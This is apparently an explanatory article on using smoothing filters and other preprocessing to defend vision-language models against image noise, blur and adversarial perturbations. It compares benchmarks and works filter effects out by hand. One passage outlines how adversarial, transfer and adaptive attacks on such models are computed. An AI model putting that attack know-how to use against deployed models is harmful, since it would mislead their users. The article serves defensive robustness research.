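# Image preprocessing defences for vision-language models: median, bilateral and Gaussian filtering and their alternatives

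## How a vision-language model takes in an image, and how preprocessing is judged

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user gives it a photograph, a chart or a scanned page with a question, and it writes an answer. Many of the images are grainy from low light, blurred, or degraded by repeated compression, and occasionally someone has altered one on purpose to make the model fail.

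Image preprocessing is any operation that changes the image before the model receives it and leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. The simplest tools are smoothing filters, which replace each pixel with a summary of the pixels around it. The Gaussian filter takes a weighted average, the median filter takes the middle value, and the bilateral filter takes an average that favours neighbours of similar brightness. Alternatives include trained networks that estimate the clean image, and methods that show the model several copies of the image. Each method is useful only if it removes more of the damage than of the content, which depends a good deal on what happens to the image afterwards.

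### From file to answer

A photograph of 2000 by 1500 pixels contains nine million numbers, because each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The model may receive far fewer, because current models first shrink an image to fit a size limit. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the source image from the exact grid of pixels that the model processes.

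Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to its Claude models, gives a limit in image tokens. An image token is a list of numbers that fills the position of a word in the language model's input, and for Claude each one represents a block of 28 by 28 pixels. At full size the photograph would need 72 × 54 = 3,888 tokens. Claude models on the standard setting accept at most 1,568 tokens and at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side, so the service shrinks the photograph to 1269 by 952. This narrows a three-pixel pen stroke to just under two pixels. The service then adds empty pixels at the right and bottom edges until both sides are multiples of 28.

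The token limit can force a resize even when both sides of an image are within the pixel limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under the 1,568-pixel limit, but the page would use 2,145 tokens, so the service reduces it to 924 by 1,307 pixels.

OpenAI documents two other schemes. GPT-6 Astra works with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a "detail" setting in the request controls how much shrinking comes first. For the older GPT-4o, the service reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels and then counts the 512-pixel squares, or tiles, that cover the result. Under the two companies' rules, the same photograph arrives in quite different states:

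| Model and setting | Size on arrival | Grid | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard resolution | 1269 × 952 | 46 × 34 patches | 1,564 |
| Claude, high resolution | 2000 × 1500 | 72 × 54 patches | 3,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail | 2000 × 1500 | 63 × 47 patches | 2,961 (before a billing multiplier of 1.2) |
| GPT-4o, "high" detail | 1024 × 768 | 2 × 2 tiles | 765 |

Some open models, such as the InternVL series, also split images into tiles. InternVL's tiles are 448 by 448 pixels, and each becomes 256 tokens. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) uses up to 12 tiles per image plus one small copy of the whole image, for a maximum of 3,328 tokens.

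Next, the vision encoder, a neural network, turns the pixels into numerical vectors. In the common design, described in Vo's *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the encoder works on small square patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 768 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into a vector. Self-attention layers then update each patch's vector using the vectors of all the others. The vector for a patch of sky can therefore reflect the roofline beside it, and a change to a few pixels can affect the vectors of patches elsewhere in the image.

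Most designs reduce the number of vectors before passing them on. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges each two-by-two group of neighbouring vectors into one token. Gemma 3 combines more vectors into each token. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it computes 4,096 patch vectors from an image of 896 by 896 pixels and averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token then covers 56 by 56 pixels, an area that can hold several letters of small print.

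The language model receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the answer so far, the image tokens v and the question q, so the probability of an answer t₁, …, tₙ is the product of the terms p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, q). The original file affects the answer only through v. If resizing erases the strokes of a house number, the model still produces an answer from whatever is left.

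### Where a preprocessing step sits

A filter changes the image file before the provider resizes it. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, sort defences by what they do to the model. Some retrain it, some adjust its parameters while it runs, and "training-free" defences leave the parameters alone and change the image or the vectors computed from it. A defence that changes only the image needs no access to the model's interior. *PDA* (2026) points out that many deployed models are available only through interfaces that reveal neither parameters nor gradients (how much the output would change with each input number). A customer of such a service cannot retrain the model but can still edit the file before uploading it.

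The provider's own preprocessing still follows the filter and can shrink the image. A filter window of 3 by 3 pixels, the square used to compute one output pixel, covers less than 2 by 2 pixels in the version of the photograph that Claude processes on the standard setting, but the full 3 by 3 on the high-resolution setting. Filter strength is therefore hard to carry over from one model to another. Shrinking also tends to blend neighbouring pixels, so it may remove part of the noise even without a filter.

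Testers can reduce this uncertainty by shrinking the image themselves before filtering it, so that the filter works on the pixel grid the model will process. Anthropic also offers a request setting that rejects an oversized image instead of silently resizing it. Anthropic warns that lossy formats such as JPEG introduce artefacts, especially over several rounds of compression. If testers open a JPEG, filter it and save it as a JPEG again, they measure the combined effect of the filter and a second compression.

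### Noise, blur, distortion and attack

A perturbation is any change to an image that leaves the right answer the same but may change the model's answer. A perturbation that was not optimised to cause errors is usually called a corruption. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides the standard collection for image classifiers, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) expands the range for vision-language models to 49 types in 133 settings.

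Random noise changes pixel values without moving anything in the image. Gaussian noise, which appears in low light, shifts every value a little. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), *ConwayNet* (2026) defines it as x + ε, clipped at 0 and 1, with ε drawn separately for each value from a normal distribution of standard deviation c. Impulse noise sets a value to 0 with probability c/2, sets it to 1 with probability c/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With c = 0.03, three values in 100 are lost entirely and the rest are unchanged. When the noise affects whole pixels, it produces black and white specks, so it is called "salt-and-pepper" noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) gives sensor malfunction and transmission errors as causes. In the colour version, each channel is corrupted independently, so the specks are coloured.

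Blur from an out-of-focus lens, a moving camera or frosted glass mixes each pixel with its neighbours. A smoothing filter also mixes neighbouring pixels, so applying one to a blurred photograph blurs it further.

Geometric distortion moves pixels but leaves their values mostly unchanged. It includes rotation, shear, changes of perspective and elastic transformations, which stretch or squeeze small regions of the image. Smoothing cannot return displaced pixels to their original positions. The boundaries between these families are partly conventional. Hendrycks and Dietterich, for example, list elastic transformations under "digital" corruptions, while Saxena and colleagues list them as geometric.

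An adversarial perturbation is a small pixel change computed to make the model give a wrong or unsafe answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over the corruptions that occur in the world, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst perturbation within a fixed budget. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation over changes δ within the budget. The attacker looks for the δ that moves the output as far as possible from the true answer, or as close as possible to an answer of the attacker's choosing.

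The usual attack budget limits how far each value may change. A bound of 8/255 means no red, green or blue value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps, so a red value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. The attacker may change all nine million values in the example photograph at once and chooses the direction for each. (A different bound, L₀, limits how many values change and suits attacks on a few pixels.) *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses 8/255 as its working bound but does not claim that the change is invisible. On LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, its attacked images lie 0.067 from the originals, compared with 0.074 for a two-pixel crop and resize and 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy. Other work uses tighter bounds, such as the 1/255 in Fu and Zhang's comparison, so a defence's score is hard to interpret without its bound.

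Random noise often changes pixel values much more than an attack does. The mildest Gaussian noise in *ConwayNet* has a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 steps of 255, so roughly seven values in ten would move further than an 8/255 attack allows. An attack does harm because its changes are coordinated. An attacker with full access to the model computes the gradient, moves every value in the harmful direction, trims the result back to the bound, and repeats. If the target is available only through a closed interface, the attacker can run the same procedure on a model they control and hope that the image also fools the target. This is called a transfer attack. Averaging over neighbouring pixels removes random noise because independent errors tend to cancel, but an attacker's changes need not cancel. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows about the filter and includes it in the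 optimisation.

### Four measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on unperturbed images. Accuracy on perturbed images is the same calculation with the altered image in place of the original. To judge a filter, an evaluator needs both numbers without the filter and both with it, on the same questions. In an invented example:

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80% | 78% |
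| Perturbed images | 60% | 68% |

The filter loses 2 points on clean images and gains 8 on perturbed ones. Reporting only the bottom row would hide the loss, and if only the filtered column were reported, readers could not tell whether the filter worked or the perturbation was never harmful. The comparison table in Fu and Zhang avoids both problems by giving clean and attacked accuracy for each defence and for the undefended model.

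Retention, which is accuracy on perturbed images divided by clean accuracy, can mislead because it rises when clean accuracy falls. Without the filter, it is 60/80, or 75%. Suppose a much heavier filter lowered clean accuracy to 64% and left perturbed accuracy at 60%. Retention would rise to 94%, even though the filter had improved accuracy on neither clean nor perturbed images.

Some questions can also be answered without the image, so Saxena and colleagues run each model with the image removed and divide the drop in accuracy by the difference between clean and no-image accuracy. If the model in the example scored 40% without the image, the fall from 80% to 60% would be a loss of half the accuracy the image added.

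Another measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. It should be reported with accuracy, because a low success rate doesn't always mean the model describes the image correctly. If the attacker wants one particular false caption, a filter that blurs the image beyond recognition can bring the success rate close to zero, but the model will still describe the image wrongly.

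### The break-even rule

Whether a filter should run on every image depends on how many of the images are perturbed. Call that share p, the loss on clean images L and the gain on perturbed images G, both in percentage points. Switching the filter on changes overall accuracy by

pG − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when pG > (1 − p)L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(L + G) > L, and so, for positive L and G,

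p > L / (L + G).

If a filter lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on clean images (L = 2) and raises it by 8 on perturbed ones (G = 8), the threshold is 2/10, or 20% perturbed images. In a batch of 1,000 images of which 100 are perturbed, the filter loses 18 correct answers on the clean images and gains 8 on the perturbed ones, a net loss of 10. With 200 perturbed images it breaks even, losing 16 and gaining 16, and with 300 it has a net gain of 10. Any gain on perturbed images is worthwhile if the filter loses nothing on clean ones, but a filter with no such gain can't make up for a loss on clean images, whatever the share of perturbed images.

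Doctors have used the same rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* reviews Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a physician should treat only when the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes that point as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is L/(L + G) with the top and bottom divided by L. Using an always-on filter is like treating every patient, including the healthy ones, because it also alters clean images.

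The rule gives every correct answer equal weight, which may be wrong for security. If a failure on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as a failure on a clean one, G is multiplied by ten and the threshold falls from 20% to 2/82, about 2.4%.

The threshold is also sensitive to measurement error, because L is usually small. Saxena and colleagues test on 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, so a 2-point loss is about 17 questions. If the filter changed 5% of the answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the 95% interval for L would run from roughly 0.1 to 3.9 points. With G fixed at 8, the threshold would then range from under 2% to about a third.

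Real image collections mix several kinds of damage, and G can be negative for some of them. Suppose 20% of the images are noisy and filtering gains 8 points on them, 10% are blurred and it loses 4, and the remaining 70% are clean and it loses 2. Overall, the filter gains 1.6 points on the noisy images but loses 0.4 on the blurred ones and 1.4 on the clean ones, a net loss of 0.2 points. Under attack, p and G are unstable because the attacker decides how many images to alter and can design the next perturbation around the filter.

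## Which perturbations cost the models most

The gain on perturbed images, G in the break-even rule, is limited to roughly the number of correct answers lost to the perturbation, because a filter can at best remove the perturbation completely. A ranking of perturbations by harm therefore shows where preprocessing could help most, even if it comes from a study that tested no filters.

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) ranks perturbations by how much they reduce models' performance on questions that require reading and then reasoning. OCR, or optical character recognition, is the conversion of pictured text into characters. The paper's benchmark, OCR-Robust, contains 812 questions, with 482 in a text part covering documents, receipts, street scenes, handwriting and pictures of mathematics problems, and 330 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Small reading errors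 matter a great deal because a model that reads a 3 as an 8 on a receipt will get the total wrong even if it adds correctly.

### Eighteen perturbations at equal perceptual distance

Cheng and colleagues first ran a pilot with 18 candidate perturbations, 100 questions and six models. They measured the strength of each perturbation with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, so that they could compare different types, such as blur and noise. For each perturbation, they searched for the settings that put the image at LPIPS distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 from the original.

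They then computed a mean relative drop. For each model and strength, this is one minus retention, averaged over all 24 combinations.

| Perturbation | Effect on the image | Mean relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | Replaces small blocks with a single colour | .461 |
| Glass blur | Displaces pixels at random, then blurs | .445 |
| Elastic distortion | Stretches and squeezes small regions | .310 |
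| Motion blur | Averages pixels along a line | .292 |
| Defocus blur | Averages pixels over a disc | .269 |
| Zoom blur | Smears pixels outwards from the centre | .237 |
| Colour shift | Moves the red, green and blue channels apart | .230 |
| Snow | Lays semi-transparent flakes over the image | .217 |
| Impulse noise | Turns scattered pixels black or white | .140 |
| Gaussian noise | Shifts every value by a small random amount | .119 |
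| Shot noise | Imitates the random arrival of light in a sensor | .091 |

The four blurs reduced performance by an average of .311, and the three types of noise by an average of .117. A slight rotation reduced it about as much as impulse noise did, while fog, frost, and changes in brightness or contrast each reduced it by less than .06.

The pilot used only 100 questions, all from one dataset, and four of its six models belong to the Qwen series. The scores also fluctuate. Accuracy should fall as Gaussian noise gets stronger, but it rose at 7 of the 18 increases in strength. The ranking of impulse, Gaussian and shot noise is therefore unreliable. The gap between noise and glass blur is much larger and probably real, at least for these models and this kind of question.

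Perturbations at equal perceptual distance also need not be equally common or equally strong in practice. A photograph taken in a dark room may contain far more noise than the pilot used, and most scanned pages contain no glass blur.

### What a smoothing filter could win back

Smoothing filters target the types of noise near the bottom of the table. For a model with 60% clean accuracy, a relative drop of .119 is a loss of about 7 percentage points. A perfect denoising filter would recover those 7 points. If it also lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 points, it would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 22% of the images were noisy. A real filter would recover less, so that share would have to be higher.

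Glass blur would lower the same model's score by about 27 points, which leaves far more to recover, but smoothing is unsuited to it. Applying a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 1 pixel to an image already blurred by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 pixels is equivalent to a single blur of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 pixels, and makes the text less legible. Smoothing a pixelated word softens the borders of the blocks without restoring the strokes inside them, and it cannot undo an elastic distortion either.

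Preprocessing could correct colour shift by estimating how far the three colour channels have moved and shifting them back. A smoothing filter would only widen the coloured fringes.

Cheng and colleagues did not test any filters, so these conclusions are based on how the perturbations work, not on measured recoveries. Their main experiment is even less informative about denoising, because none of its five perturbations is random noise. It used glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow. They chose these partly for how well each separated strong models from weak ones, and dropped pixelation because it made characters unrecognisable.

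### Charts fail where text survives

The main experiment applied each of the five perturbations at three strengths, which gives 15 conditions, to 16 vision-language models and two pipelines that transcribe the image first. Cheng and colleagues summarise the results with worst-case retention, the lowest accuracy in any of the 15 conditions divided by clean accuracy. They report an average of 0.826 on text and 0.676 on charts, tables and geometry. (Averaging the individual scores they publish gives 0.83 and 0.69.)

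Taking the lowest score across 15 conditions exaggerates the harm somewhat, because one score will fall below the rest by chance alone. This affects both parts of the benchmark, though, and is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Colour shift accounts for much of the gap. It ranked only seventh in the pilot, but at its highest strength several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on charts, tables and geometry. A five-pixel shift hardly changes a large black heading, but it can split a thin line on a chart into coloured copies that no longer match the legend. How much a perturbation harms accuracy depends on which details are needed to answer the question, so no single ranking can hold for all images.

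Two kinds of model behaved very differently on this part of the benchmark. Gemini-3-Flash is a closed model from Google, and the Qwen3-VL "thinking" models are open models that Alibaba trained to reason at length before answering. Multiplying clean accuracy by the two retention scores gives approximate accuracies:

| Model, on charts, tables and geometry | Clean | Average over 15 conditions | Worst condition |
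|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.5% | 70% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 70% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 77.0% | 68% | 44.6% |

On charts, the larger Qwen model scored almost 7 points higher than Gemini-3-Flash on clean images, about the same on average, and nearly 13 points lower in the worst condition. Someone choosing between them for charts would need to know what damage to expect, which neither the clean score nor the average shows. The two were much closer on text, with worst-case retention of 0.875 and 0.920. Size was no guide to robustness, as the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 had higher worst-case retention than the 38-billion-parameter version on both parts.

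Cheng and colleagues also conclude that asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably improve its worst case. This is true of retention, but accuracy in the worst condition can still rise. On charts, tables and geometry, the step-by-step prompt raised the clean accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 49.4% to 76.1%, while its worst-case retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594. Its accuracy in the worst condition rose from about 31% to about 45%, so a user would be better off with the prompt.

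Perturbations can also reinforce each other. In a further pilot on text with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. For most other pairs, the drop was closer to the sum or below it. These are small effects on one model, whose clean accuracy was about a point higher in this pilot than in the main experiment.

GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly with no image, often because the question already contained the necessary numbers. Perturbing an image can't affect answers that don't depend on it, so the drops in all these scores probably understate the harm to questions that require the image.

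### Transcribing the image first

The two pipelines separated reading from reasoning, which might avoid the problem. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a small model specialised in reading documents, transcribed each image, and a language model answered from the transcript alone.

With GPT-5.1 as the language model, the pipeline's clean accuracy was 52.90% on text and 26.36% on charts, tables and geometry, compared with 60.58% and 49.70% when GPT-5.1 received the images directly. Gemini-3-Flash in thinking mode, a stronger reasoner, raised the pipeline's accuracy to 65.15% and 48.79%, but it scored 79.05% and 69.70% when it received the images directly. Most of the accuracy loss was already present without perturbations, probably because a transcript keeps a chart's labels but loses the heights of its bars.

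The GPT-5.1 pipeline had the highest average retention of all 18 systems on charts, tables and geometry, at 0.982, but it had few correct answers to lose. In its worst condition it got about 21% of the questions right, compared with about 38% for GPT-5.1 on the images.

Cheng and colleagues tested only one OCR engine, so they cannot tell how much of the loss comes from poor transcription and how much from reducing a picture to text. A better engine might do well on receipts but seems less likely to help with geometry diagrams.

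### Two other rankings

Saxena and colleagues used general questions about images and did not match their perturbations for perceptual distance. Each has a low, middle and high setting that the researchers chose separately. On MMBench, the high setting cost these families of open models the following numbers of percentage points:

| Perturbation | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
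| Enlargement ("upsample") | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Elastic distortion again does great harm. The result for enlargement is surprising because making an image bigger does not by itself discard detail. Saxena and colleagues hypothesise that interpolation, which fills in new pixels between the existing ones, shifts the patch statistics away from those the vision encoder was trained on. Strong JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL families by less than one point, and the mildest Gaussian noise caused no loss.

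Noise generally does little harm, but shot noise lowered InternVL's and Gemma's scores by 12 to 13 points, more than glass blur did. That leaves room for a good denoiser to help. The drop may be this large because the noise is so strong. If the high setting means an average of five photons per pixel at full brightness, as is usual for this kind of simulation, the standard deviation at mid-grey is about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for the strongest Gaussian noise in the same benchmark.

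The glass blur results were also strange. The low setting reduced scores by 8.1 points on average, more than the high setting did. The only listed parameter that increases with the setting is the width of the blur, so more smoothing coincided with less harm. Perhaps the extra blur evens out the jagged edges left by the displaced pixels. If so, a light smoothing filter might help with mild glass blur, despite the simple argument against blurring twice, and this would be easy to test.

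MMBench depends heavily on the image, and removing it lowers the models' scores by 46.7 points on average. The second benchmark, MMMU-Pro, relies more on reasoning. Removing the image there lowers scores by only 11.9 points, and perturbations cause correspondingly smaller drops.

The results in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) match OCR-Robust's on blur but not on distortion. The benchmark has 40 corruptions at five strengths. For many of them, the maximum strength was set at the point where a person could still recognise the image. On a reduced version of the benchmark, 11 models averaged 65.0% on clean images. Blur lowered that average by 9.9 points, compression by 8.8, noise by 7.0 and local changes of shape by 5.7. Transformations of the whole image, such as rotation, lowered it by 1.1.

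Noise therefore did more harm than distortion here, and compression did about as much harm as blur, although it was almost harmless in the tests by Saxena and colleagues. The models differ. GPT-4o lost 9.8 points to changes of shape and 6.6 to noise, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.8 to changes of shape and 11.8 to noise. Several of the models in Qiu and colleagues' average are also much older and weaker. But the choice of perturbation strengths probably matters as much as the choice of models.

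Random noise is not the most damaging perturbation in any of the three rankings, but it can still lower accuracy considerably when the answer depends on fine detail. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that salt-and-pepper noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about aircraft types from 94.8% to 90.2% at a density of 5% and to 84.1% at 15%. The strongest of three Gaussian blurs lowered it to 80.8%.

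### Tests of newer models

Researchers have tested newer models, though mostly with noise. An expanded version of the benchmark that Saxena and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and supports the same main conclusion about resizing and geometric distortion. *BRUCE* (2026) applies corruptions of increasing strength to science questions and includes Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its results deserve little weight, since Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the clean images of one multiple-choice set. *BRUCE* attributes this to difficult questions, but guessing should have scored higher, so a fault in the prompting or scoring seems more likely.

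The most recent evidence comes from *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), which added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 15, 25 and 40 (out of 255) to computer-drawn scenes and put the same questions to ten current models. At the highest noise level, Claude Opus 5 lost the most, 6.1 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1. Jawaid and colleagues warn that the small differences are not a precise measure of robustness. Clean geometric drawings are also a poor guide to how models handle grainy receipts.

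*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows that stronger noise can still reduce the accuracy of GLM-5.3, a language model connected to image input through a trained adapter. On MMMU-Pro, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 made no measurable difference. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points at 0.25 and by 9.4 points at 0.50 (95% interval 3.3 to 15.6).

Even a perfect denoiser would have helped little on the drawn scenes. If it lowered scores on clean images by 2 points and recovered everything Claude Opus 5 lost at the highest noise level, about a quarter of the images would have to be that noisy for the gains to offset the losses. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share would have to be about 95%.

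## Gaussian, median and bilateral filters worked on the same pixels

A smoothing filter can lower accuracy on clean images because it applies the same arithmetic to ink as to dirt. The amount of each it removes depends on the size and contrast of the marks, and can be calculated by hand for a patch of a few pixels. The examples below use greyscale values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a light grey background of 200 and, unless another size is given, a 3 by 3 pixel window.

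### The formulas

The Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in the window, and the weights fall with distance. Write I(q) for the brightness at position q and d for the distance between p and q. The output at p is then

G(p) = Σ w(d) I(q), with w(d) proportional to exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the window and the weights add up to 1. The spatial scale σ, in pixels, sets how quickly the weights fall. A common 3 by 3 version uses the weights (1 2 1; 2 4 2; 1 2 1)/16, with semicolons between the rows. These are the weights of a Gaussian with σ of about 0.85, cut off at the edge of the window.

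The Gaussian filter takes less computation when it is split into two passes. Averaging along the rows with weights (1 2 1)/4, and then along the columns with the same weights, gives the same result as the full 3 by 3 kernel with six multiplications per pixel instead of nine. The difference grows with the window size. At 15 by 15 pixels, two passes need 30 multiplications per pixel, while a single pass needs 225.

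The median filter has no weights. Its output is

M(p) = median of I(q) over the window,

which for nine pixels means sorting the values and taking the fifth. The only thing to choose is the size of the window. Sorting again at every pixel is slow, but neighbouring windows share most of their pixels, and Yang, in *Median Filters and Their Applications to Image Processing*, presents an algorithm for images that runs much faster than conventional sorting.

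The bilateral filter is a Gaussian filter with a second set of weights, which depend on brightness. Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues, in *A Gentle Introduction to Bilateral Filtering and its Applications*, trace the idea to work from 1995. Its present name comes from Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*. The output is

B(p) = (1/K) Σ exp(−d² / 2σₛ²) exp(−(I(p) − I(q))² / 2σᵣ²) I(q),

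where K is the sum of all the weights. The spatial scale σₛ works as before. The brightness scale σᵣ controls how different a neighbour may be before the filter ignores it. With σᵣ = 25, a neighbour 25 steps brighter or darker than the centre keeps 61% of its spatial weight, one 50 steps away keeps 14%, and one 100 steps away keeps 0.03%. If σᵣ is very large, every neighbour keeps its full weight and the result is an ordinary Gaussian blur.

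The brightness weights change from pixel to pixel, so the two-pass shortcut no longer works. Tomasi and Manduchi say the filter takes twice as much computation as a single-pass filter of the same size. They also suggest calculating the similarity weights in advance, which is practical because there are only 511 possible differences between two 8-bit values. The documentation for one software version, *cv.bilateralFilter*, still describes the filter as "very slow compared to most filters". For small windows this matters little here, since running a vision-language model takes far more computation than any of these filters.

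### A speck and a stroke

Suppose one pixel in the background is black, with value 0. Eight of the nine values in its window are 200, so the median is 200 and the speck disappears. The neighbouring pixels stay at 200, because each of their windows also contains only one black value.

The Gaussian filter gives the speck a weight of 4/16, so the centre becomes 200 × 12/16 = 150. The four pixels beside it fall to 175 and the four diagonal ones to 187.5. The total darkness is unchanged but is now spread over nine pixels.

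The bilateral filter leaves the speck at 0. The speck's neighbours differ from it by 200 steps, eight times the brightness scale, so their weights are multiplied by exp(−32), or about one part in 80 trillion, and the speck is averaged almost entirely with itself. The filter's weakness is that it preserves sharp differences in brightness even when they come from a black speck on grey paper.

A long vertical stroke now replaces the speck. It is one pixel wide and has value 40, like a thin line of ink. A window centred on it holds three stroke pixels and six background pixels. The fifth of the nine sorted values is 200, so the median filter erases the stroke. The Gaussian kernel gives the middle column half the total weight, so the stroke rises to ½ × 40 + ½ × 200 = 120, and the columns on either side fall to 160. The bilateral filter keeps the stroke at 40, because the background differs from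 it in value by 160 and has a combined weight of about a billionth of the stroke's.

Tomasi and Manduchi show the same effect in a photograph of a kitten, whose whiskers stay crisp although they are much thinner than the filter's window. When the window is centred on a whisker, the filter averages only whisker pixels.

When the stroke is widened to two pixels, the median filter no longer erases it. A window centred on either column now holds six dark values and three light ones, so the stroke stays at 40, and the background beside it stays at 200. The Gaussian filter raises both columns to 80. The bilateral filter again makes no visible change.

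A faint stroke exposes the limit of the bilateral filter. Let the stroke be one pixel wide with value 180, like a light pencil line. It differs from the background by only 20 steps, so each background pixel keeps exp(−0.32), or 73%, of its spatial weight. The new value is

(180 + 0.726 × 200) / 1.726 ≈ 188.4.

The pixels next to the stroke fall to about 196, so their contrast with the stroke drops from 20 steps to about 8. The plain Gaussian does only slightly worse, leaving the stroke at 190 and the pixels beside it at 195.

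| Mark on a background of 200 | Original value | Gaussian | Median | Bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated speck | 0 | 150 | 200 | 0 |
| One-pixel stroke | 40 | 120 | 200 | 40 |
| Two-pixel stroke | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Faint one-pixel stroke | 180 | 190 | 200 | 188 |

No filter in the table removes the speck and keeps the one-pixel stroke. The median filter removes both, the bilateral filter keeps both, and the Gaussian filter weakens both, but the speck more than the stroke.

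A median filter removes a long straight stroke that fills less than half its window, so a 5 by 5 median erases strokes up to two pixels wide and a 15 by 15 median erases strokes up to seven. *Preemptive Hallucination Reduction* (Arif, Rabby and colleagues, 2025) used a 15 by 15 median to preprocess images for a language model, but blended the result as 1.5 × original − 0.5 × filtered. This sharpens the image, so a lone pixel 20 steps too dark becomes 30 steps too dark.

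### How much noise each filter removes

On specks the median is clearly the best of the three. On Gaussian noise it is slightly worse than the weighted average. If each pixel has an independent error of standard deviation s, an average with weights wᵢ has an error of standard deviation s√(Σwᵢ²). The squared weights of the 3 by 3 kernel add up to

(4 × 1² + 4 × 2² + 4²) / 16² = 36/256,

and the square root is 0.375. Noise of 20 steps, the mildest level in *ConwayNet*, therefore falls to 7.5 steps. The median of nine values leaves about 0.41 of the standard deviation, or 8.2 steps. An equal-weight average would do better than either at 0.33, at the price of more blur.

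Impulse noise reverses the order, and the median filter does better than the Gaussian. Suppose the noise turns 3% of the pixels on a flat background black or white, half of each. The Gaussian filter spreads each corrupted pixel over its neighbours, so about 24% of the pixels now carry some error. The median fails only if at least five of the nine pixels in a window have turned black, or at least five white, which happens in about two of every ten million windows. Even with 30% of the pixels corrupted, only about 1.1% of the flat background stays black or white after one pass. Both results fit Yang's general rule that the median does better the heavier the tails of the noise distribution are, meaning the more often it produces extreme errors.

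Photographs can contain both impulse noise and Gaussian noise. *Some statistical properties of median filters* (Ataman, Aatre and Wong, 1981) compared the median filter with a weighted average called a Hanning filter on a mixture of the two. The median did better when the impulses were large or the Gaussian noise was relatively weak.

How much noise the bilateral filter removes depends on the size of each error, so no single figure describes it. With σᵣ = 25, if one pixel is 20 steps too dark and its neighbours are correct, the filter reduces the error to about 6 steps. If the pixel is 60 steps too dark, 51 steps remain. The Gaussian filter would leave a quarter of the error in both cases.

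So the brightness scale has to match the noise. Paris and colleagues report a recommended setting of 1.95 times the standard deviation of the local noise. By that rule, a scale of 25 suits noise of about 13 steps, and noise of 20 steps needs a scale of 39. At 39, the filter would still preserve a dark ink stroke, but it would blur a pencil line of brightness 180 almost as much as the Gaussian does.

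Copying the settings from a tutorial is risky for the same reason. An example in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, uses a window nine pixels across and sets both scales to 75. With those settings and a full 9 by 9 window, the formula above raises the one-pixel ink stroke in a greyscale image from 40 to about 112, and the pencil line from 180 to about 198. This is partly because the large window contains nine stroke pixels and 72 background pixels.

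### Edges under heavy noise

Textbooks often recommend the median filter because it smooths an image without blurring edges. This is true of straight edges in a clean image. Next to a boundary between pixel values of 40 and 200, the 3×3 window holds six values from the near side and three from the far side, so the median is exactly the near side's value.

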